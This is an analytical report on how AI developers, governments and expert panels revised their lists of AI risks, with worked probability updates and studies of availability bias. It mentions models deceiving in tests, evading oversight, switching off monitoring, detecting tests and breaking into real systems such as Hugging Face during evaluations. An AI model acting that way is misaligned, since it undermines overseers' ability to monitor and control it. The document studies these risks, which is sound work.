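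| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Added harmful manipulation; expanded its approach to models that resist correction or shutdown | Its own research on manipulation; possible future models |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally | If one developer paused while others carried on, the world could be less safe |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Added lower thresholds for CBRN and for stealth and situational awareness | To spot less extreme risks sooner |

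The core of these lists has changed little. All three companies have listed help with biological weapons and some form of autonomous or self-improving AI since their early editions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also listed cyberattacks from the start. The model releases of these years therefore mostly raised the probability of dangers the companies had already named.

The treatment of autonomy changed the most. Google DeepMind (2024) listed autonomy as a separate domain. Google DeepMind (2025) shifted to deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with those of its developers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a threshold for models that can understand their situation and evade basic oversight so well that the company can't rule out their significantly undermining human control. The threat model seems to have become more detailed, since the ability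 to hide from monitors is a step towards loss of control, while working autonomously is not harmful in itself.

It is harder to tell whether demonstrations caused these revisions. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) discussed the September 2025 edition alongside recent tests in which models had plotted and deceived. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* by Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), refers to "potential future scenarios" and doesn't mention those tests. The tests may well have influenced the company, but it was the journalist who connected them to the new edition.

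In April 2025, OpenAI cited a demonstration as a reason for changing its methods. Advances in reasoning models let the company release better models more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up. This doesn't suggest that the advances made OpenAI rank one danger above another.

The events of August 2026 had a more direct effect. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's "Critical" thresholds. OpenAI said its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face intrusion. In 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. But it was still working on the new version when it determined that its upcoming Astra system might have reached that level for cybersecurity.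 OpenAI confirmed the rating in its *Safety overview* (2026) when it released Astra in September.

Axios reported that OpenAI also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Such delays are expensive for a company competing to release the best model, so they are better evidence of what OpenAI considered urgent than a new heading would be. Comparing only headings would also miss that Anthropic's February 2026 revision dropped a commitment to pause, which changed what the company had promised to do about a risk.

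### Persuasion leaves one list, manipulation joins another

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list in September. Both companies had much the same public evidence, which suggests that their lists reflect more than their beliefs about risk.

Their explanations differ less than their lists do. OpenAI wrote that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. It said it would keep banning the use of its products for political manipulation and investigating influence operations, but that persuasion did not meet its criteria for tracking. OpenAI didn't specify which criterion persuasion failed, but a harm that builds up gradually across many people would presumably be hard to classify as instantaneous or irremediable.

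Google DeepMind set its threshold for manipulation at a model that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm as a result. In the 2026 edition, Google DeepMind called this threshold exploratory and said the research behind it was at an early stage. It also argued against very costly security for such models, because the harm would unfold more slowly and society could defend itself. Both companies saw manipulation as a problem that society could address. For that reason, OpenAI chose to handle the risk elsewhere, while Google DeepMind kept it on the list with moderate security.

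The companies' different rules for which risks to include explain much of the contrast. Some disagreement probably remains, since Google DeepMind must think manipulation could plausibly cause severe harm.

Regulation may explain some of the rest. In July 2025 the European Union published a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI, listing four risks they should assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google agreed to sign it that month. Flynn and colleagues attributed the new category to the company's research and did not mention the Code, so the Code's influence is a guess based on timing.

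In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote explicitly to meet Californian and European rules. The framework covers the same four risks as the Code, including manipulation, which returned to an OpenAI list 13 months after the company had stopped tracking persuasion. It also set a much lower threshold for severity, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

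OpenAI's view of the risk seems to have changed much less. It defined tiers of dangerous capability for the other three risks but not for manipulation, and it repeated that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI (2026) also said that the Preparedness Framework, which didn't track persuasion, remained the foundation of its approach. The company therefore had one current list that included manipulation and another that left out persuasion, so anyone inferring OpenAI's beliefs from either document would have needed to know its intended audience.

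A heading in a risk list is therefore weak evidence that the organisation considers that risk urgent. The evidence is stronger if the organisation also sets a measurable threshold, pays for tests and commits to a significant sacrifice when a model crosses the threshold. By that standard, OpenAI's decision to list manipulation again in 2026 was a small change.

### What public bodies added and dropped

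Governments have their own reasons for changing a risk list. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

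Kyle said the change was needed to protect citizens and national security, and the government presented it as part of its plan for economic growth. The government did not cite anything a new model had done. Kyle said that the institute's focus would change but its work would not. The announcement came three days after the UK and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, so politics is a more likely explanation than new evidence that bias does less harm. The institute also continued to study loss of control, which its new name might not suggest.

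The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and supported by about 30 countries, narrowed in a similar way between its first edition, in January 2025, and its second, in February 2026. Both editions use the same three broad categories of risk, but the second dropped the separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, environmental harm, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research. It added a section on human autonomy, which covers people's growing reliance on AI. According to the second edition, its scope is limited to emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the work of a new United Nations scientific panel. The missing sections therefore reflect a division of labour and are not evidence that the writers had stopped worrying about market concentration.

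The team also published two interim updates, because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. The October 2025 update is closer to a direct response to demonstrations, because it covered the progress of reasoning models and what this meant for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the monitoring of AI systems. The November update dealt with safeguards. A short update mostly covers what has changed, so a risk that stayed equally serious for ten months would hardly appear in it.

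The Singapore Consensus lists agreed research priorities rather than risks. The first edition came out of a conference in April 2025. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the second after another conference in May 2026. The first edition divided safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The second added a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society to withstand failures and misuse.

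The contributors gave an unusually specific reason. A rise in incidents of misuse and malfunction had convinced them that efforts to prevent harm were not enough. They also said new models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. These claims support spending more on resilience, because they mean that prevention fails more often than people had hoped and that defenders have more flaws to repair. They don't show that cyberattacks are now more urgent than biological weapons, and the contributors did not rank the two.

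Another international group ranked the risks very differently. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the first in a planned annual series. Its contributors, many from Chinese companies and universities, named crime, damage to the integrity of information, and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. They classed effects on employment among the harms that accumulate slowly. They thought catastrophic risks could have far-reaching consequences, but that nobody yet understood their triggers well enough.

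Crime and false information come first on this list because they are already causing tangible harm, and the contributors drew partly on records of AI incidents. OpenAI's five criteria do not require that anyone has been harmed yet.

### How lists influence the next demonstration

Once a company lists a risk, it usually starts testing for it. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower CBRN threshold. Six months later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed the new model separately against that threshold and the older, higher one. If a model ever crosses the lower threshold, the result will draw attention to weapons risks and may help keep them high on the next list.

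OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can be measured, which strengthens this feedback between tests and risk lists. Risks without a test tend to stay off the list, and a company has less reason to develop tests for risks that aren't on its list. OpenAI's research categories partly remedy this, because the company promises to work on threat models and measurements for the risks in them, but they don't include inequality or concentration of power.

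Suppose a company runs ten independent tests a year for weapons risks and none for concentration of power. If each test has a one-in-five chance of a result striking enough to make the news, the chance of at least one about weapons is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The chance of one about concentration of power is zero, even if a handful of firms are taking over the economy. Someone who compared the two risks using the year's results would learn more about what the company tests than about which risk is larger.

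Research funding can follow the same pattern. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research by their importance and by how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. Six of the ten most promising areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities, and the paper recommended that funders support such tests. The survey excluded governance and sociotechnical research to keep to one kind of work, so research on inequality could not have ranked among the top ten.

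The survey's sample may also have raised the tests' rankings. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had published in the areas on the list and encouraged them to rate only what they knew, so people who build tests probably supplied many of the ratings for tests. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and CBRN tests ranked second overall based on just three ratings. The team described the results as directional for reasons like these.

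Real incidents can also arise from testing. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a closed test, and Axios reported that Anthropic then found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations. Companies that test capable agents more give them more chances to escape.

Defenders of the present lists can reply that the threat models came first, and researchers built tests where those models were clearest. For biological weapons, for example, OpenAI tests whether a model can help at each of five stages: coming up with the idea, then acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. Specialists knew these stages before language models existed. Inequality has no such sequence for a single model to complete. It depends on who owns the systems, which jobs employers cut and how governments tax the gains, so a capability test would leave out the most uncertain factors.

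This is a good explanation of why some risks have tests and others don't, and inventing a laboratory test for inequality just to balance the list would waste money. But a clear threat model doesn't make a risk larger. The specialists in the MIT study ranked power centralization near the top, yet none of the three companies has a threshold for it.

Google DeepMind's experience with manipulation also suggests that an organisation can list a risk before a mature test for it exists. For concentration of power, researchers could track how much computing capacity the largest firms own, or who gets to use the strongest unreleased models. These measures change gradually and seldom reach a dramatic milestone, so a year without headlines is no evidence that the risk has fallen.

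## Working out how far a demonstration should change a ranking

A ranking revised after a demonstration may be no better than the old one. Judging it requires an estimate of how far the demonstration should have moved the experts' probabilities. The calculation takes only a few lines and is only as good as the guesses that go into it, but it separates the claim that an AI system can do something from the claim that harm will follow, which are easy to confuse.

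### Changing one link at a time

The procedure is to write out the threat model, identify the link that the demonstration bears on, and change only that link's probability. The other links keep their old values unless there is a separate reason to change them.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a chain of events that fits many threat models. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it in a way that could cause harm, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. A test score is mainly evidence about the first step, as in the hospital attack example.

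Some events affect two links at once, sometimes in opposite directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the ninth wave of its expert panel (May and June 2026), reports that some panelists took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. That inference is reasonable for the capability link. But withholding a model also keeps it from criminals, so the probability of access should have gone down, at least until other developers caught up.

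Marking the right link takes care because the ability tested may not be the one the threat model requires. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a dangerous-capability test's significance depends on whether the ability transfers to the environments, tools and permissions on the path to harm. For example, a model that writes a working exploit in a laboratory has not yet done so on a hospital's network with staff watching. Modest scores can still matter, according to the paper, because several moderate abilities can support effective action when somebody combines them in a suitable workflow.

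### The ceiling

Suppose an expert gives a capability the probability p, and a demonstration then proves that the capability exists. With C for the capability and H for the harm:

P(H | C) = P(H and C) / P(C) ≤ P(H) / p

The left side is the probability of harm once the expert knows the capability exists. The inequality holds because the harm and the capability together cannot be more probable than the harm alone. Proof of the capability therefore multiplies the expert's estimate by at most 1/p. If the harm cannot happen without the capability, the multiplier is exactly 1/p.

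Two experts are ranking two risks, A and B. Risk A requires a capability that AI might gain by 2030, and if AI gains it, the chance of harm is 20%. Risk B doesn't depend on that capability and has an 8% chance of causing harm. The experts agree on all of this and differ only over how likely AI is to gain the capability.

| | Probability of the capability (p) | Ceiling (1/p) | Risk A before | Risk A after | Risk B |
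|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.25 | 4 | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Second expert | 0.9 | 1.1 | 18% | 20% | 8% |

The demonstration moves risk A above risk B for the first expert. The second expert already ranked A higher, so that order stays the same. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. Neither has learned anything about attackers or defences, so the 0.2 has not changed. They now give the same number because they had disagreed only about the capability. If two experts still disagree about a risk after a convincing demonstration, they probably disagree about a later link, and another test of the same capability won't help.

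The ceiling is most useful as a check on big jumps. Suppose an expert thought there was a 50% chance that a capability existed, then raised their estimate of the risk from 2% to 20% after seeing it demonstrated. The demonstration can account for a rise to at most 4%. To justify the rest of the increase, the expert needs a reason to think that access, intent or defences are worse than they had assumed.

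The justified increase is often smaller than the ceiling, partly because people can commit crimes and build weapons without AI. If the first expert had also seen a 2% chance of harm A without the capability, the starting estimate would have been 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 6.5%, and the estimate would have roughly tripled to 20% instead of quadrupling. A demonstration may also fall short of proof. If it raises the first expert's probability for the capability from 0.25 to 0.5, risk A goes from its original 5% to 10%, which is still enough to overtake risk B.

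A demonstration in 2026 means the capability has come early, which leaves more time before 2030 for somebody to misuse it. If the chance of an attack is 5% a year once the capability exists, that comes to 5% over one year and about 19% over four. The expert can account for this by letting p be the probability they gave to the capability arriving this soon. This is lower than the probability of its arriving by 2030, so the ceiling is higher.

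### Evidence about what a model tends to do

A single demonstration can prove that a model is capable of something, such as deception, but not that it is prone to it. A model that deceives once may have misread an instruction or had few other options. The right tool for judging propensities is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds.

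Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a model tends to switch off its monitoring when the monitoring gets in the way of a task. Engineers then catch the model doing this during ordinary work. The expert thinks this had a 60% chance of happening if the model has the tendency and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Dividing 60% by 20% gives 3, so the expert multiplies the odds by 3 to get 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance.

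Now suppose that researchers built a test to draw the behaviour out. They gave the model a goal, told it that nothing else mattered, and made the monitoring the only obstacle. A model with the tendency might switch the monitoring off 90% of the time, and a model without the tendency might do so 75% of the time. The ratio is only 1.2, so the estimate rises from 10% to about 12%, even though the transcript of this test could easily be the more dramatic of the two.

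If the harm requires the tendency, the probability of the harm changes in proportion to the probability of the tendency. A loss-of-control risk of 4% would rise to 10% after the incident at work and to about 4.7% after the test, so only the incident would move it above risk B, which is at 8%.

Such a test can be quite informative when the model behaves well. With the same figures, a model that has the tendency leaves the monitoring on 10% of the time and a model without it 25% of the time. The ratio is 0.4, which lowers the estimated probability that the model has the tendency from 10% to about 4%. But Bengio and colleagues found that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and a good result is much weaker evidence if the model may behave well only when it detects a test.

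Repeating a test does not always add evidence. Five independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would combine to a ratio of about 2.5 and raise the estimate to roughly 22%. But five variations on the same artificial scenario may provide little more evidence than one, because they are not independent: whatever would make a harmless model misbehave in one would probably do so in the others.

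### When urgency or rank changes and probability does not

A demonstration can justify moving a risk up a ranking even if the long-run probability of harm doesn't change. For example, an expert might be almost certain that AI will eventually gain some dangerous ability, and put the chance that it ever leads to disaster at 20%. If the defences take three years to build and the expert expects the ability in 2033, the work can wait until 2030. If a demonstration in late 2026 then convinces the expert that the ability will arrive in 2030, the work has to start in 2027. The risk should therefore move up a list of what to do first, but the 20% estimate can stay the same as long as the work starts on time. If it doesn't, the expert should raise that estimate as well.

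A risk can also fall in rank without becoming smaller. When the first expert's estimate for risk A rose from 5% to 20%, risk B dropped from first place to second, even though the estimate for B stayed at 8%. It would be false to report that the expert had become "less worried" about B. A funder with a fixed budget might still sensibly move some money from B to A, but a large enough cut might cause B to grow.

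### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

Real experts have given answers that show how much they think capabilities matter. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities given on the assumption that some other event has happened. Here the assumption was about AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These were the median expert's answers:

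| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The ratio is largest for the nearest date, as one would expect if rapid progress brings the danger forward as well as adding to it. The written reasons fit this, since optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would get that large, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first.

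A fivefold increase is too much to attribute to any one demonstration, because it is the difference between two scenarios, and a demonstration changes only how likely each scenario is. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, leaving out the panel's middle scenario. The overall estimate for 2100 is then 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. A demonstration that doubled the chance of rapid progress would raise that to 6%. Rapid progress may also not cause all of the fivefold difference, because a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways, such as weaker regulation, that make catastrophe more likely on their own.

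The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause, and the institute calculated AI's share of that risk for each person. For the median expert, AI's share was roughly 30% if progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. The share from other causes therefore falls from about 70% to a third, though those causes need not be any less likely. With rapid progress, the median expert put the total risk at 15% by 2100, which leaves about 5 percentage points for other causes. With slow progress, an AI risk of 2% that makes up 30% of the total also leaves about 5 points for other causes. These figures are rough, because medians from different questions don't have to add up, but they show how far a risk can fall in a ranking without getting smaller.

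Panelists disagreed about AI's share partly because they classified catastrophes differently. Those who gave a high share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Those who gave a low share thought that the main non-AI routes were substantial dangers by themselves. Two panelists could therefore agree on how likely a given war was but disagree on whether to count it toward AI's share.

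Rapid AI progress raises several risks by different amounts, which can change their ranking. The median expert expects it to multiply the chance of an AI catastrophe by five, but cybercrime losses in 2031 by only about one and a half. It also comes with a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. A demonstration that made rapid progress seem more likely could therefore move catastrophe up the ranking, even if it gave experts more reason to worry about every risk on the list.

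The ranking also depends on how large a harm must be to count. The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Deliberate weaponization was in a lower tier, along with transport accidents. An expert could therefore reasonably rank weapons first for catastrophes but much lower for harms of this size.

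### The case that capability is a poor guide to harm

By default, the procedure leaves the later links of a threat model unchanged. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think those links matter most. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, whose effects depended on how people used them. Their example of misuse is a fraudulent email. An attacker has to collect personal details, choose a target, write a convincing message and exploit the stolen login. A model that writes persuasive messages completes one of these steps, and it can't distinguish a marketer's request from a thief's. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences at later steps, in email filters, browsers and staff training.

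Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, systemic risks such as inequality, concentrated power and heavy job losses in particular occupations become "far more important" than catastrophic ones. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is zero, but further research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the earth until better measurements resolved the uncertainty.

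The comparison supports taking new evidence about misalignment seriously, since evidence can move such an estimate a long way in either direction. It doesn't support ranking misalignment low, because a 2% chance of an impact was a good reason to point telescopes at the asteroid straight away. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, likewise disputes setting aside a category of speculative risks and giving it less priority.

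The reply's main point about diffusion is that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious institutions, set the pace. Hospitals were slow to adopt AI tools for predicting sepsis, but the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. AI companies adopt new models fastest. The danger that AI speeds up AI research and then escapes control doesn't depend on the model spreading beyond the company that built it.

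Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that their argument about slow adoption applies only to some risks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they use it for jobs, because firms have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new capability has much effect. Attackers can skip those steps, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on how well society can withstand attacks.

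Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have for years been better than any human at finding software flaws, that anyone could download them, and that they came to be used mainly for defence. But they recall a period in the early internet when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk again, and they think public models are at most a few months behind the best ones. So even they would presumably give the later links a fairly high probability for a poorly defended hospital.

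They wrote that essay in response to Derek Thompson, a journalist who had taken up their argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). They say Thompson accepts their claims about jobs but not about risk, because AI develops abilities that even its developers didn't foresee. This is a fair objection to updating only one link. If a model surprises everyone at hacking, it may have other untested abilities, and an expert should raise the probability of those a little too. The surprise is still not direct evidence of whether anyone will use those abilities or whether the defences will hold.

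Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a system which broke the rules to complete a simple errand would be shut down and redesigned immediately, long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. In a later incident, OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The failure surfaced during testing, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and it was far from a catastrophe. But their prediction of an immediate shutdown was too optimistic, and the agents did the damage without outside firms having to adopt them first. The normal-technology argument is strongest for jobs and weakest for loss of control, where the developer may be the only adopter that matters.

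Narayanan himself allows for an exception. In a keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said the framework is correct unless some discontinuity arrives, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He added that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay that, according to its title, uses two case studies to show that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. OpenAI's mathematical proofs came two months later, so this may no longer be true. A clear demonstration of such research would be unusual because, by Narayanan's account, it could also change what happens after the capability link.

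The framework also implies that people should react calmly to disappointing models. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says in a heading that readers who moved towards the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it. Someone who thinks harm depends mostly on deployment and defences has little reason to change their ranking after a single weak or strong release.

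Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to the calculations in this section. The title of another essay on their list, from 2024, calls probabilities of existential risk from AI too unreliable to inform policy. They have a point, because if an expert invented p, the ceiling of 1/p is invented too. The ceiling is still useful for checking whether an expert's estimates before and after a demonstration are consistent, but it can't show that either estimate is right.

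### Whether better forecasters saw more risk

Most experts never write down p, so nobody can check their reaction afterwards. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is an exception. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT, with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

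| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, so both had good reason to update. On average, the most they could justifiably multiply a risk by is about 10 for the superforecasters and 4 for the experts. The Olympiad result alone would allow a superforecaster to multiply a risk by 43, but only if the risk were tied to that ability as closely as risk A is to its capability. No plausible route to harm requires the ability to win a gold medal in mathematics. The medal is indirect evidence of abilities that do matter, such as long chains of correct reasoning, so it justifies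 a smaller increase.

The institute found that the correlations between people's short-run accuracy in predicting AI and their beliefs about various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results therefore give no reason to put more weight on the better forecasters' views of the long-run danger.

The accuracy scores behind that result covered all 38 questions, though, including ones on renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. A forecaster who was right about AI and wrong about hydrogen prices could end up with an average score. The domain experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions, yet the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. With so few questions, luck also makes up a good part of anyone's score, which would hide any modest correlation between accuracy and views on risk. The result is a reason not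 to defer to either camp based on its record so far, but it doesn't show that skill at predicting AI is unrelated to views on risk.

In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most.

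Agreeing on such questions in advance makes it harder to react unevenly to good and bad news. The first expert in the example above, who would raise risk A from 5% to 20% if the capability appeared by 2030, also has to lower it to zero for that period if 2030 passes without it. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average to the original 5%. A capability that fails to appear doesn't make the news, so an expert who responds only to demonstrations will keep revising their estimates upwards.

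## Testing whether a change comes from salience

An expert whose estimates rise after every demonstration may be judging the danger by how easily it comes to mind. Researchers have measured this habit in students, doctors and homeowners, and their methods might be adapted to look for it in rankings of AI risks.

### The availability heuristic and availability cascades

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes ten studies of the availability heuristic. In one, people heard a recording of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. One group wrote down the names they could remember, averaging 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. A second group of 99 people judged whether the recording had more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

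Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because common things tend to be easier to remember. It fails when something other than frequency, such as fame, makes the examples memorable. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of people who see an overturned car by the road and temporarily think an accident is more likely.

No AI catastrophe has killed millions, so nobody can remember one. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge such events by imagining how they might come about, and that a single compelling story can make an event seem probable. They also expected people to imagine only simple stories in which most things stay the same. An expert who sees a model break into a network may picture it attacking today's hospitals, without considering that the hospitals might improve their defences in the meantime. Updating one link at a time carries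 a similar danger if the expert never rechecks the others.

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explained how the same shortcut can affect a whole society. Somebody voices a worry, usually after a striking event, and other people repeat it. The repetition makes the risk easier to bring to mind, so it seems more probable to the next person. Some people join in because they know little about the subject and assume others know more (an informational cascade). Others repeat a view they may not hold because they want approval or fear criticism (a reputational cascade).

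Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State on the site of a chemical dump. Residents' fears filled the local press, and in 1978 the state declared a health emergency. In 1980 a panel of experts reviewed the evidence for the governor and endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but President Carter still ordered the relocation of another 700 families that May. Kuran and Sunstein report that later studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents. Yet in 1987 Americans ranked hazardous waste sites as the country's top environmental problem. A fear can last for years without good evidence if people keep repeating it.

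### Doctors after a memorable case

Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, tested whether experts resist this effect within their own field, using the records of 7,370 emergency physicians at 104 US hospitals for military veterans. These doctors saw patients with shortness of breath 416,720 times between 2011 and 2018. In about 1% of the visits, they diagnosed a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can cause shortness of breath. Ly compared how often each doctor tested for these clots before and after diagnosing one, and adjusted for patients' pulse, cancer history and other signs of risk.

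On average, the doctors tested 9.0% of these patients. In the ten days after a diagnosis, the rate was 1.4 percentage points higher than in the ten days before (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.34), a relative increase of about 15%. Clots are not contagious, so one patient's clot is almost no evidence about whether the next patient has one.

Ly also checked whether the doctors had become more cautious in general. After diagnosing a clot, they did not order significantly more thyroid tests or hand X-rays. After diagnosing a collapsed lung, they did not test significantly more for clots. The effect seems to have been specific to the condition they had just seen.

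It is less clear how long the effect lasted. Ly found no statistically significant increase in any of the next five ten-day periods, but their confidence intervals included the original 1.4 points. Testing was 0.87 points higher in the 60 days after a diagnosis than in the 60 days before. A 1.4-point rise that lasted only ten days would average about 0.23 points over 60 days, so some of the effect probably lasted longer. Ly also couldn't tell whether the extra tests were unnecessary or whether the doctors had previously been testing too little.

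Emergency physicians learn fairly soon whether a patient had a clot, but people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe get no such feedback. There is little reason to think they are less susceptible to salience than physicians are.

### Flood insurance and forgetting

*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) studied a slower version of the same pattern in US flood insurance records. In communities hit by a major flood, the number of policies per person peaked a year later at 9% above its level before the flood. It then declined, and after nine years the difference was no longer statistically significant. Prices can't explain this, because the government sets them nationally and they hardly changed after a flood. Homeowners had access to flood maps and decades of records throughout.

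Gallagher compared the pattern with a standard model of learning, in which people estimate the yearly chance of a flood from the whole record. Ignoring any initial belief, the estimate is the number of floods divided by the number of years. Five floods in 50 years give an estimate of 10%, and another flood the following year raises it to 6/51, or about 12%. A homeowner who remembers only the last ten years, with one flood, also starts at 10%, but the new flood raises their estimate to 2/11, or about 18%. Their estimate falls again once they forget that flood.

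In Gallagher's simulations, the model that used the full flood record could not reproduce both the large jump and the quick decline. The versions that fitted best gave less weight to older floods, so Gallagher relates the pattern to learning with forgetting. A new flood is real evidence, and people who have forgotten the earlier evidence have reason to react strongly to it. But Gallagher notes that the availability heuristic would also fit the data. Migration would fit too, since people who move to a town may not know about its past floods.

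### Four tests for AI rankings

These studies suggest four questions to ask when a ranking of AI risks changes after a demonstration:

1. Does the change fade even though no contrary evidence has appeared?
2. Does it spread to risks on which the demonstration has no bearing?
3. Is it as large after a weak demonstration as after a strong one?
4. Do null results, such as a model failing at a dangerous task, move people as much as alarming results do?

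Salience is a likely explanation if the answer to any of the first three questions is yes or the answer to the last is no, although each test can give a misleading result.

Fading is hard to observe in AI because few months pass without a notable new demonstration. Some declines are also justified. The estimated probability of a disaster "by 2030" should fall a little each month that passes without one, because less time remains, so researchers should ask about the next five years each time. As with floods, a decline may mean that people have forgotten good evidence. A change can last without being sound, as Love Canal showed.

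Researchers can test for spread much as Ly did with thyroid tests, by checking risks that the demonstration says little about. If a model breaks into a company's network, experts have little reason to raise their estimate of the harm from biased hiring software. If they do raise it, the news has probably made them more worried about AI in general. Researchers would need experts' probabilities, not just their rankings. They would also have to choose the comparison risks in advance, because a demonstration of rapid progress can be evidence about many risks at once.

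Gallagher's data allow a rough version of the test for strength. Unflooded communities in the same television market as a flooded one also bought more insurance, though the increase was only about a third as large. It was no larger when the flood had hit the county whose flood history was most like their own, although that flood should have been more relevant to them. For AI, researchers have to allow for what experts already knew. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network in late 2026 was a stronger result than Claude Mythos Preview's success against a small one in April, but anyone who had already updated on the April result may have had less to learn from the later one.

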